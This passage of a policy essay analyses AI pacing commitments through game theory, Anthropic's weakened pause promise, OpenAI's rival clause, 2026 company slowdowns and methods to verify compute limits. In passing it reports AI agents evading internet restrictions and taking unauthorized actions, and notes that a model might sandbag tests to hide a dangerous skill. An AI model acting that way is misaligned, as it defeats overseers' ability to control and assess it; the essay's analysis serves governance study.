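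Another of their examples is the patent. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, the promise has served its purpose, and keeping it only deprives the public of the benefits of letting anyone copy the invention.

A promise to stop at a dangerous capability resembles the patent. It brings immediate goodwill, and perhaps some restraint from rivals, and it requires little sacrifice while the capability is years away. Once the capability is within reach, the company has already received those benefits, and keeping the promise means giving up a model that could attack a power grid but could also find software flaws for paying customers or speed up the company's own research. A government that keeps such a promise would sacrifice military advantage and hurt voters' savings. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*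 estimates that about 40 percent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

The evidence will usually still be unclear when the trigger is reached. Anyone who would rather continue can then argue that the model hasn't quite met the threshold, without openly breaking the promise.

### A game between two states

Rivalry makes this worse. In the table, two states each decide whether to stop, and each cell gives state A's result first. The numbers are illustrative.

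| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma that Axios' headline refers to, if B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by stopping. A does better by continuing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both stopped.

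A penalty, such as trade sanctions, for a state caught breaking its promise to stop can make mutual stopping stable. If the penalty is 2 and the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth 4 − 2p on average. When p is above one half, that is less than the 3 each state gets if both stop, so neither gains by continuing alone. But if the payoff for racing alone rises from 4 to 6, cheating is worth 4 even when detection is certain, so a penalty that negotiators set today may be too small by the time the capability arrives.

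Mutual racing may also remain stable despite the penalty. If only a state that has kept its own promise will punish the other, neither is punished when both keep racing. Each still gets a payoff of 1, and neither has a reason to stop first.

The game also changes if both governments believe that a state racing alone would probably lose control of its models, which cuts its gain from 4 to 2. Each then prefers to stop if the other stops, because 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to continue if the other continues. Mutual stopping and mutual racing are both stable without any penalty, and which one occurs depends on how much each government trusts the other to stop. If A thinks B will stop with probability q, stopping is worth 3q on average to A and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. A therefore does better by stopping if q is above one half.

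A catastrophe would presumably also hurt the state that stopped. If both states lose 2 whenever either continues, the required trust is still one half, because stopping alone does not protect a country from a disaster that its rival would cause anyway.

All this assumes that both governments believe in the danger. A government that thinks the warnings are exaggerated still expects to gain 4 by racing alone, so it continues unless a penalty deters it. The other government expects this and continues too.

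### What Anthropic promised, and what replaced it

The best-documented case of a promise weakening is Anthropic's. In its original policy, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires" a pause in training if scaling outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic later described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, quotes that wording and notes that version 3.0 removes it.

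Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. Its promises to delay now depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields such as AI.

Anthropic will delay development if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good.

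In the most likely situation, which falls between these two, rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless or secretive. The policy does not commit Anthropic to a delay in that case. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

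Anthropic's main argument is that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise in anticipation.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such trials end. Governments had moved slowly. The old policy also implied some protections that no single company may be able to provide alone. RAND, an American research institute, describes security against the most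 capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defends it with more enthusiasm in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had pushed for the change for about a year, and he says it corrects design flaws and that he would want it even without the recent politics. He argues that binding promises are harder to get right than he once thought. A company may be bound to a measure that does little for safety, and its staff may then follow the letter of the rule and ignore its purpose. He also doubts that one company pausing alone would alarm the world, and he expects others to see it as crying wolf while the evidence remains unclear. He accepts that pausing alone might someday be the best option, but doesn't want the company committed to it in advance.

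Karnofsky reports that under the old policy, the consequences of crossing a threshold put pressure on the company's own assessment of risk, a problem that matters for any trigger. Williams and Freund say more bluntly that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one could mean very expensive protections or a pause. Karnofsky treats this pressure as a reason to loosen the promise, but it is at least as good a reason to have somebody else decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

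The timing fits Kydland and Prescott's account well. In May 2025 Anthropic put in place the protections against chemical and biological misuse that its policy required, at what it calls reasonable cost. According to Karnofsky, by early 2026 its leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing much more demanding thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protections ready without something like a pause, potentially for years. The company kept the promise while the burden was manageable and withdrew it before the burden became very large. Its reasons may all be sincere, but that would still fit the account, since the government in the flood-plain example is sincere too.

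Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have attracted more scrutiny than a report that admits a high risk and justifies the release will. Actually pausing would also have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously. Williams and Freund fear that companies that copied the old policy will weaken theirs, and they argue that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation.

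They still ended up fairly positive about the change, because they had never thought a pause likely and prefer an honest weak promise to a strong one that the company would not keep. The old policy also had an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended the clause to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

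Many readers had nonetheless taken the promise as binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one quoted sceptic says he would "probably feel pretty betrayed right now" if he had ever believed in the policy. Two governments could make the same mistake with a treaty if they understood an escape clause differently and discovered this only when the clause mattered.

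### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause, which lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the clause's conditions. One of them, staying more protective than the rival, is a weak requirement if the rival has almost no protections. And if several companies have such a clause, each can use another's reduction to justify its own, while staying slightly more careful than the company it is responding to.

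Still, OpenAI's clause has a better starting point than Anthropic's new policy. OpenAI begins with strong safeguards and may lower them if a rival does not match them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to do the same, but now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

In the two-state game, the outcome can depend on what each player does by default. Two players who will stop unless the other continues will both stop, but if each will continue unless the other stops, both will continue even though each was willing to stop. An agreement between states should therefore make stopping the default, with a right to resume if the other side cheats.

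### How much restraint companies showed in 2026

Companies slowed down several times in 2026 though no law forced them to. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face made OpenAI pause its training. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for models it meant to deploy. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it wrote in *Path to Astra*. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

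After disclosing three incidents in July, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of that training had resumed by early September.

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was different because no incident prompted it. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's initial training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models, to safety and security work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*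 (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic separately held back the general release of some new models until its misuse filters improved, and limited the internal use of another.

| Restraint | What it cost | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of some training, and a later start for its largest run | Mainly OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use of its best models, with no end date | Mainly OpenAI |
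| GPT-6.1 Astra | The income and attention from an October release | Anyone could see that it was not on sale, but only OpenAI could see its internal use |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks of riskier training, and some tests | Mainly Anthropic |
| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks, and the work of over 100 people | Anthropic, and evaluators it admits |

There is no reliable estimate of any of these costs. Constantin's (2026) *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial". Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports his reason, which is that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead. The shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, but this reveals little about what investors thought of the delay.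 Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that an index company was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. The company had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the blog accepts that the company probably did move something. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. They could presumably tell whether a large run had begun, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November report.

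This record is evidence against the claim that no company will ever slow down alone. In the game, stopping alone for a few weeks has a positive payoff, partly because restraint brings its own rewards. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

But the delays that have ended lasted only weeks, most followed an embarrassing incident, and the companies chose when to start and stop them. These delays are weak evidence about whether a company would halt for a year or more while a rival catches up. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he names no observation that would change his mind.

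### What Washington and Beijing said

Governments gave even less sign that they would stop. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies held accountable for what they create but stressed the need to stay ahead. Both remarks appear in Qi's (2026) Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. At the end of the month, the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

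The Chinese experts in Qi's article saw no real conflict between Amodei and his American opponents, because they thought both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. They called for more coordination among major economies and for open, inclusive governance. Statements by experts in a state newspaper do not commit Beijing to anything. The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed on in late September also does not commit either side to slowing down.

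Johnson's argument describes the outcome in the game where one side stops alone and gets nothing while the other gets 4. If Beijing reads American proposals as containment, it has little reason to think the United States is more likely than not to hold back. Politics could still change the American position. Democrats won a majority in the November midterm elections, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority. But an American promise would also have to survive later elections.

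Some people in Washington say they would accept a slowdown once the American lead was large enough. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people there how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that no measured gap will be enough, because other signs of Chinese strength, many of them irrelevant or misread, also add to the fear of losing. A promise to slow down once the lead is larger has no trigger unless somebody specifies how many months that lead must be. The promise is also time-inconsistent, since a government that has just worked to widen its lead will be reluctant to let it shrink.

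### What a slowdown would cost the American lead

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones without the help Chinese companies get from following closely. These companies train on the outputs of American models, buy data more cheaply a few months later, and copy methods that others have shown to work. With this help, Chinese models trail by about seven months, measured from public release. The true gap is probably about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while.

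The larger figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies appear to make up half of that lead by copying through distillation. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, it adds about three and a quarter months. American companies that gave up half their compute would then lose roughly three and a quarter months of their lead.

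ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. Restricting compute or the use of AI in AI research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Waiting longer to release finished models might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. If learning from American models saves China six months and American companies delay each release by another six months, the balance might hardly change.

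This would change the payoffs for the leading country. If the United States gets more from slowing down alone than the payoff of 1 it gets when both countries race, it should slow down even if China continues. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that Washington could regulate without an agreement. China, as the follower, would not get the same protection by slowing down first.

The conclusion is strongest for longer waits before release, which are the least useful kind of slowdown. As ChinaTalk acknowledges, they do not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, so they would do little about recursive self-improvement. The argument also does not cover a complete halt, which would let China catch up eventually, however slowly it moved. The evidence on distillation is also scarce. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that copiers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. If that reduction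 lasts, a later American slowdown would deprive China of less data, though the American lead would be larger to begin with.

New American chip controls may widen the gap further. According to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, China gets nearly a quarter of its compute by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. If it lost both, it would fall almost three months further behind by the same rule of thumb, although the largest Chinese companies have stockpiled chips. A wider gap would make an American slowdown safer for Americans but, by Qian's argument, not much more likely.

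### Devices that could hold a promise in place

A commitment device penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. Karnofsky rejects the idea of "binding ourselves to the mast", an allusion to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. States cannot bind themselves that firmly, but some arrangements come closer than others.

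An AI law could start a limit automatically as soon as a named body reported a dangerous finding. The limit would then stay in place if no one acted, whereas today companies are free to continue unless someone acts. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also start without a new decision. The law could also delay any repeal. Kydland and Prescott suggested that changes to economic policy rules should take effect only after two years, so that a government could not bend the rules for short-term gain.

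A legislature can still rewrite its own law. In 1985 the US Congress ordered automatic spending cuts whenever the budget deficit exceeded yearly targets. The Supreme Court struck down the mechanism the next year because the official who determined the cuts answered to Congress. Congress repaired the mechanism in 1987 but relaxed the targets, and in 1990 it replaced them. The law had some value, since legislators had to vote openly to escape it. But they held those votes when the cuts were about to hurt, and legislators would face the same pressure over an AI limit. A two-year delay on repeal would make it harder to give in to that pressure, but it would also keep a mistaken limit in force for two years unless the law specified what evidence would end it.

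**Outside evaluators.** In the game, evaluators raise the chance of detection but add no penalty, so they need to report to somebody who can impose one. Anthropic took a small step towards more independent reviewers in April 2026, when it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This limits management's choice of reviewer, but the trust cannot halt a training run. Outsiders could not audit the date in Amodei's essay either, but the prospectus carries a legal penalty, because a company that misleads investors can end up in court.

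**Reciprocal inspection.** If each state can inspect the other, neither needs a court, because it can punish cheating by resuming its own development. Suppose one state cheats and races alone for a fraction t of the period before the other finds out and joins in. The cheater gets 4 for that fraction and 1 for the rest, an average of 1 + 3t. This is less than the 3 it would get if both held back, provided t is below two thirds, so even fairly slow detection could deter cheating without sanctions. The calculation fails if a few weeks alone bring an irreversible lead, which is what people fear from recursive self-improvement. A state that wants to leave could also invent an accusation, so inspectors from both sides should have to sign any finding of cheating. The argument also assumes that inspectors can find a hidden training run, which is a question about verification.

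Some promises bind only if others join. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown but not a unilateral pause, and released Claude Fable 5 a few days later. Tech Trenches dismissed the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that some rival would always refuse.

The game gives a better reason to make such promises. A state whose promise takes effect only when its rival joins cannot end up stopping alone. The state gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival refuses, and 3 if both join and comply. Such a promise may be enough where trust is the obstacle, but it does not prevent cheating after both have joined, so it needs inspection as well.

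Requiring everybody to join gives each party a veto. If six companies each have an independent 0.8 chance of joining, the chance that all six join is 0.26. Negotiators could instead require just enough participants to make racing unattractive for the rest, but the United States and China are the only two leading states, so both would have to join. Negotiators must also decide what counts as joining. Anthropic's policy calls for strong evidence about its competitors' protections, which no competitor has a duty to supply.

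Karnofsky's warning about rigid promises applies to all of these devices, since a treaty that froze today's tests would soon bind its members to outdated ones. The members could instead specify in the treaty who decides whether the trigger has been reached, how long that body has to decide, and what happens if it cannot agree, and let that body's staff update the tests as models change. A company or government would then find it harder to escape the limit by reinterpreting the evidence, which is the easiest way out of a promise that has become burdensome.

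## Can compliance be verified in time?

Reciprocal inspection deters cheating only if inspectors can find a forbidden training run before it gives the cheater a decisive lead. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts an interview in which JD Vance was asked whether the United States would consider pausing frontier development if the risks became intolerable. He answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Verification research is meant to remove that doubt, and it is the largest government investment that the conditional position calls for.

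*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a state's declared chips are doing what the state reports, and that the state has no undeclared chips. A state could pass every check on its declared chips and still be cheating by keeping others undeclared.

### Where the chips are

Chips are easier to track than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, reports that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

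To take an inventory, officials compare chip makers' production and sales records with the number of chips each state declares. Inspectors also visit the declared sites to count the chips and check for tampering.

Timing a chip's replies can also help to prove where it is. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the computer. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), the American start-up Lucid Computing offers both a register of chips and a check of this kind, which uses a network of such computers. The check works only for chips whose owners have enrolled them.

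The main weakness of any inventory is its margin of error. Suppose sales records show a million chips in a country and inspectors find 980,000. The missing 20,000, or 2 percent, may have broken down or never arrived, or they may be running in a hidden cluster. Smuggling makes the sales figure less reliable, and developers can rent chips in a country outside the agreement.

### Whether a cluster trains or serves models

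Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors first determine whether chips are training new models or running finished ones, because their draft bans large training runs but lets companies keep using existing models.

Training a model and running it produce different patterns of network traffic. When thousands of chips train one model, they have to combine their results repeatedly, which creates heavy traffic across the whole cluster. A finished model usually fits on a small group of chips, and each group can answer users without exchanging much data with the others.

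Inspectors could therefore install network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. The owner declares each job, and a computer trusted by both sides checks whether that job would have produced the copied data. Power meters are a cruder option, but they reveal less about the owner's business.

Power and bandwidth meters cannot show what the chips are computing, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from serving users, because the model spends much of that training producing answers. A tap captures more, but confirming from the recorded data that a cluster ran only the declared job is an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would make heavy traffic at one site a less reliable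 sign of training.

### How large a training run is

Officials could begin with a reporting system that needs no new hardware. A developer would notify its government before a large run, and the cloud company would check that notice before providing the chips. The UN brief describes this as technically feasible. But a developer that owns its data centre has no cloud company to check the notice.

Inspectors can calculate the largest training run a cluster could have completed by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the time they ran. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 29 days.

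The same calculation explains why the MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Those chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which a run is prohibited, but could in 18 days pass 10^22 FLOP, above which a run requires approval.

This gives only an upper limit. A cluster that could have trained one very large model may have trained fifty small ones, so inspectors need to look at individual jobs. The leading method is to repeat some of the work:

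1. During training, the developer saves its code, its data and regular snapshots of the model's weights. It gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if the developer changed the file.
2. The inspectors then choose stretches of the run at random.
3. A secure computer that both sides have examined starts from one snapshot, repeats the training up to the next and compares the results. The inspectors learn only whether they match.

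Chips do not always produce identical results when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat may be able to hide something within them. A developer might also write code whose results reproduce correctly but which serves a forbidden purpose. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need tests that detect code and data designed to do this.

### What a random sample can show

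Suppose 1 percent of the jobs on a declared cluster break the rules, and inspectors re-run 300 jobs chosen at random. The chance that all 300 comply is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation. That chance hardly depends on how many jobs the cluster runs, as long as it runs far more than 300.

The chance of detection depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 0.1 percent of jobs break the rules, it falls to 26 percent, and inspectors need to re-run about 3,000 jobs to bring it back to 95 percent. If 1 percent of jobs break the rules but re-runs expose only half of the violations they cover, the chance is 78 percent. If re-runs of honest work fail to match 1 percent of the time, a compliant cluster will produce about three false alarms in every 300 re-runs, and someone will have to investigate each one.

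One enormous forbidden run might also count as a single job among 100,000, and a sample of 300 jobs would almost certainly miss it. Inspectors should therefore sample hours of chip time instead of jobs. If the forbidden run takes up a fifth of the cluster's time, a random sample of 20 hours has a nearly 99 percent chance of including part of it.

These checks do not detect undeclared chips. A state that declares 90,000 chips and hides 10,000 can run every declared job honestly. All 300 re-runs will then match, as they would if there were no hidden chips, so the result gives a rival no evidence that there are none. If the hidden chips were H100s, they could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in a month.

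The Institute for Progress (IFP) would leave most of the work of finding hidden clusters to intelligence agencies, using informants, intercepted communications, satellite and infrared images, and records from the chip supply chain. Whistleblowers may help too, depending on how many people know about the cluster and how loyal they are.

### Smaller runs, smaller clusters

More efficient training makes hidden clusters harder to find. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that trend continues, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train in a month today would take about 3,300 chips next year, 370 in three years and 41 in five. An inventory that could reliably detect 10,000 missing chips would not reliably detect 41.

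Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so their methods would not cover a run that small. Governments could lower the threshold every year, but inspectors would then have to visit far more sites, including ordinary businesses and universities. Opponents fear this expansion of the inspectors' mandate.

The problem is less severe for the first model to reach a dangerous capability. Its developer will probably need a very large cluster, because methods that use less compute come later. Compute checks are therefore most useful for stopping the leaders, and become less useful as others learn to reach the same capability with fewer chips.

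### Whether tests were done as reported

A state will want proof that its rival tested a model, but the rival will not want to hand over the weights. The tester will not want to hand over the questions either, since a developer could train on them. Confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips, can help. The developer supplies the model, the tester supplies the questions, and both examine the program that will run the model on the questions. The chip runs that program in protected memory, and each side learns only the result.

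The chip can also sign a statement identifying the model it ran. This would stop a company from testing one model and releasing another. Lucid already sells signed receipts that identify the model, the machine and the results of any checks.

According to the UN brief, the protection is unlikely to withstand every method available to a state. A state with physical access to the chip might extract its secret keys or use a laser to change bits in its memory. Each side must also trust whoever designed the chip. China, for example, would have to be confident that an American chip had no back door. Baker and colleagues expect that security features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any verification method. But whoever controls these features may also be able to switch the chips off, so the researchers suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement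 action.

A test can be run exactly as reported and still measure a model's abilities poorly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification says that evaluating frontier models remains difficult. If a model deliberately did badly to hide a dangerous skill, the chip would still certify the misleading score.

### Whether AI is automating AI research

This is the hardest of the five claims to check with hardware, because the chips are running inference whether a model is designing an experiment for its successor or writing software for a customer.

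AI Frontiers therefore proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, much of which the companies already keep. They would start with the jobs that use the most compute, find out what each one was for and question the staff. They could also check whether companies comply with limits on how long agents work without a person, or on how much compute a company devotes to internal use of its models.

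But inspectors with access to a company's systems might still not understand what they see. OpenAI's own staff missed the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. Foreign inspectors would know a company's systems less well than its staff, and employees might try to mislead them.

An AI inspector could read far more than a human one. In IFP's version, a trusted model would examine a company's secret files, report only whether the company had kept the agreement, and keep no memory of what it had read. But both countries would have to trust that model, and they would be relying on AI to check whether AI was dangerous.

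Inspectors might do better to check which model a company uses for its own AI research than to decide how much of that research is automated. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, suggests in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* verifying that the model is a specific one that has passed certain tests. This check would suit Amodei's proposed waiting period, because inspectors could confirm that researchers were still using the old model. They would also need to know that no other chips were running the new one.

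### How near the tools are

The most detailed forecast is in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It assesses how well compliance with several kinds of agreement could be verified as of July 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
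|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The fourth row covers most of the limits that a conditional agreement would impose. Harack and colleagues think that developing ways to verify these limits could take only a few years. One of their schemes would put purpose-built verification devices into data centres. The parties would also build one data centre that all of them had checked, where they could analyse sensitive records without exposing them. The forecast is cautious in assuming that training will spread across small data centres, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that treaties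 may have to cover secret military work. But it still depends on engineers building devices that nobody has yet used for this purpose at scale.

The UN brief found much less agreement about verification hardware that could work between rival states. Optimists expected it to reach production at scale in two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it impossible. The brief itself expects sophisticated on-chip features to take a few years to develop and install widely, and recommends starting with self-reporting and audit trails that are hard to falsify.

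In a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use equipment (security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters), and the others rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. It will probably be possible to circumvent the equipment until substantial research has been done.

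Several imperfect layers of verification can make a good system if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss a violation half the time, independently, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But the layers available today are probably not fully independent, because a government that can frighten its engineers into silence may defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

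The three 2025 studies also drew on some of the same experts. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND and the Oxford papers, and the UN brief acknowledges him, Baker, Harack, Scher and Trager for taking part in its expert discussion. The studies' shared conclusion that verification could work is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion from three separate groups.

The newest study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, brings in more Chinese expertise. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November 2026, and its twelve authors include researchers from China and the West. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and consultation with authorities and industry.

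Some in China are interested in verification methods that do not require handing over secrets. Dong points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. IFP wants a prize competition for faster proofs of this kind, which suggests that current proofs are too slow for routine use on large models.

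Whether five years is soon enough depends on when the danger arrives. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2031. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, while a simple METR forecast projects that over 99 percent of the tasks will be automated by 2032. The verification tools would be about three years late if the company leaders are right, and only just in time if the METR forecast is.

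### Who pays for the research

The Oxford forecast assumes a serious effort, but there has hardly been one so far. IFP estimates that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification.

The clearest public figure for 2026 is the $13 million that Lucid, a fifteen-person company, raised in its first funding round, which closed on 4 November. The investors include Halcyon Futures and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to Nexithon Technologies, Lucid plans to spend the money on a verification cluster and trials with AI companies and public bodies, but also on product development and existing client work, so not all of it will go to work that a treaty could use.

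According to IFP, a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack-scale system more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. Lucid's whole funding round would buy at most four rack-scale systems.

Britain is spending public money on related research. The *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) offers grants of £100,000 to £3 million. The grants are part of an initiative backed by nearly £50 million, according to *ARIA Scaling Trust*. The programme funds research on how AI agents can trust each other when they negotiate and work together. Some of its cryptography may be useful to inspectors, but the money should not count as spending on treaty verification.

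The pilots are correspondingly small. In the summer of 2026, Amodo was building a system with network taps to re-run sampled work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid was running a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification tools. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which makes the results more credible than a company's own demonstration.

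IFP wants the US government to do much more. Its August 2026 proposals include a consortium led jointly by the American AI institute and industry, shared hardware for testing, prizes, a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify, and a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's predecessor did similar work on detecting nuclear tests.

Inspections will cost money, and it matters who pays. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. OpenAI, the company under investigation, paid for them, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. An inspector who needs the inspected company's credits to finish the job is in a weak position if the two disagree. A Californian bill, SB 813, provides for certifying independent verifiers by 2028, but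 certification alone would not fund their work.

### Tools first, or an agreement first?

IFP wants better verification tools in place before an international agreement. It argues that, with current methods, governments could enforce an agreement only through intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, so a plan to pace AI would become a pause. Better tools would let governments restrict the most dangerous research and leave other uses of AI alone.

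AI Frontiers replies that human inspectors could verify even detailed limits now, and that such an agreement could last for years while engineers improved the technology. It answers the objection that inspectors would learn trade secrets by arguing that rival states can already get them from spies, departing employees and cyberattacks. That is partly true, but a company that loses some secrets to theft will still resist opening all its files. The proposal also focuses on companies, and generals are even less likely to admit foreign inspectors. Inspectors inside known laboratories also would not find chips hidden elsewhere. To find those, AI Frontiers relies on sales records, satellite images and electricity use, with all the errors of an inventory.

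Still, an agreement would help the engineers. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. Neither country will trust a network tap that only the other has examined, so neither can finish the work alone.

How much governments can check today depends on the limit they choose. Outsiders can see fairly easily that a data centre has shut down, because it then uses little power. Checking a speed limit on recursive self-improvement requires knowing which model each team is using and for what. Most supporters of the conditional position want narrow limits because these have smaller downsides, but narrow limits also need the most research to verify. People willing to accept a blunt halt have less reason to wait for verification tools.

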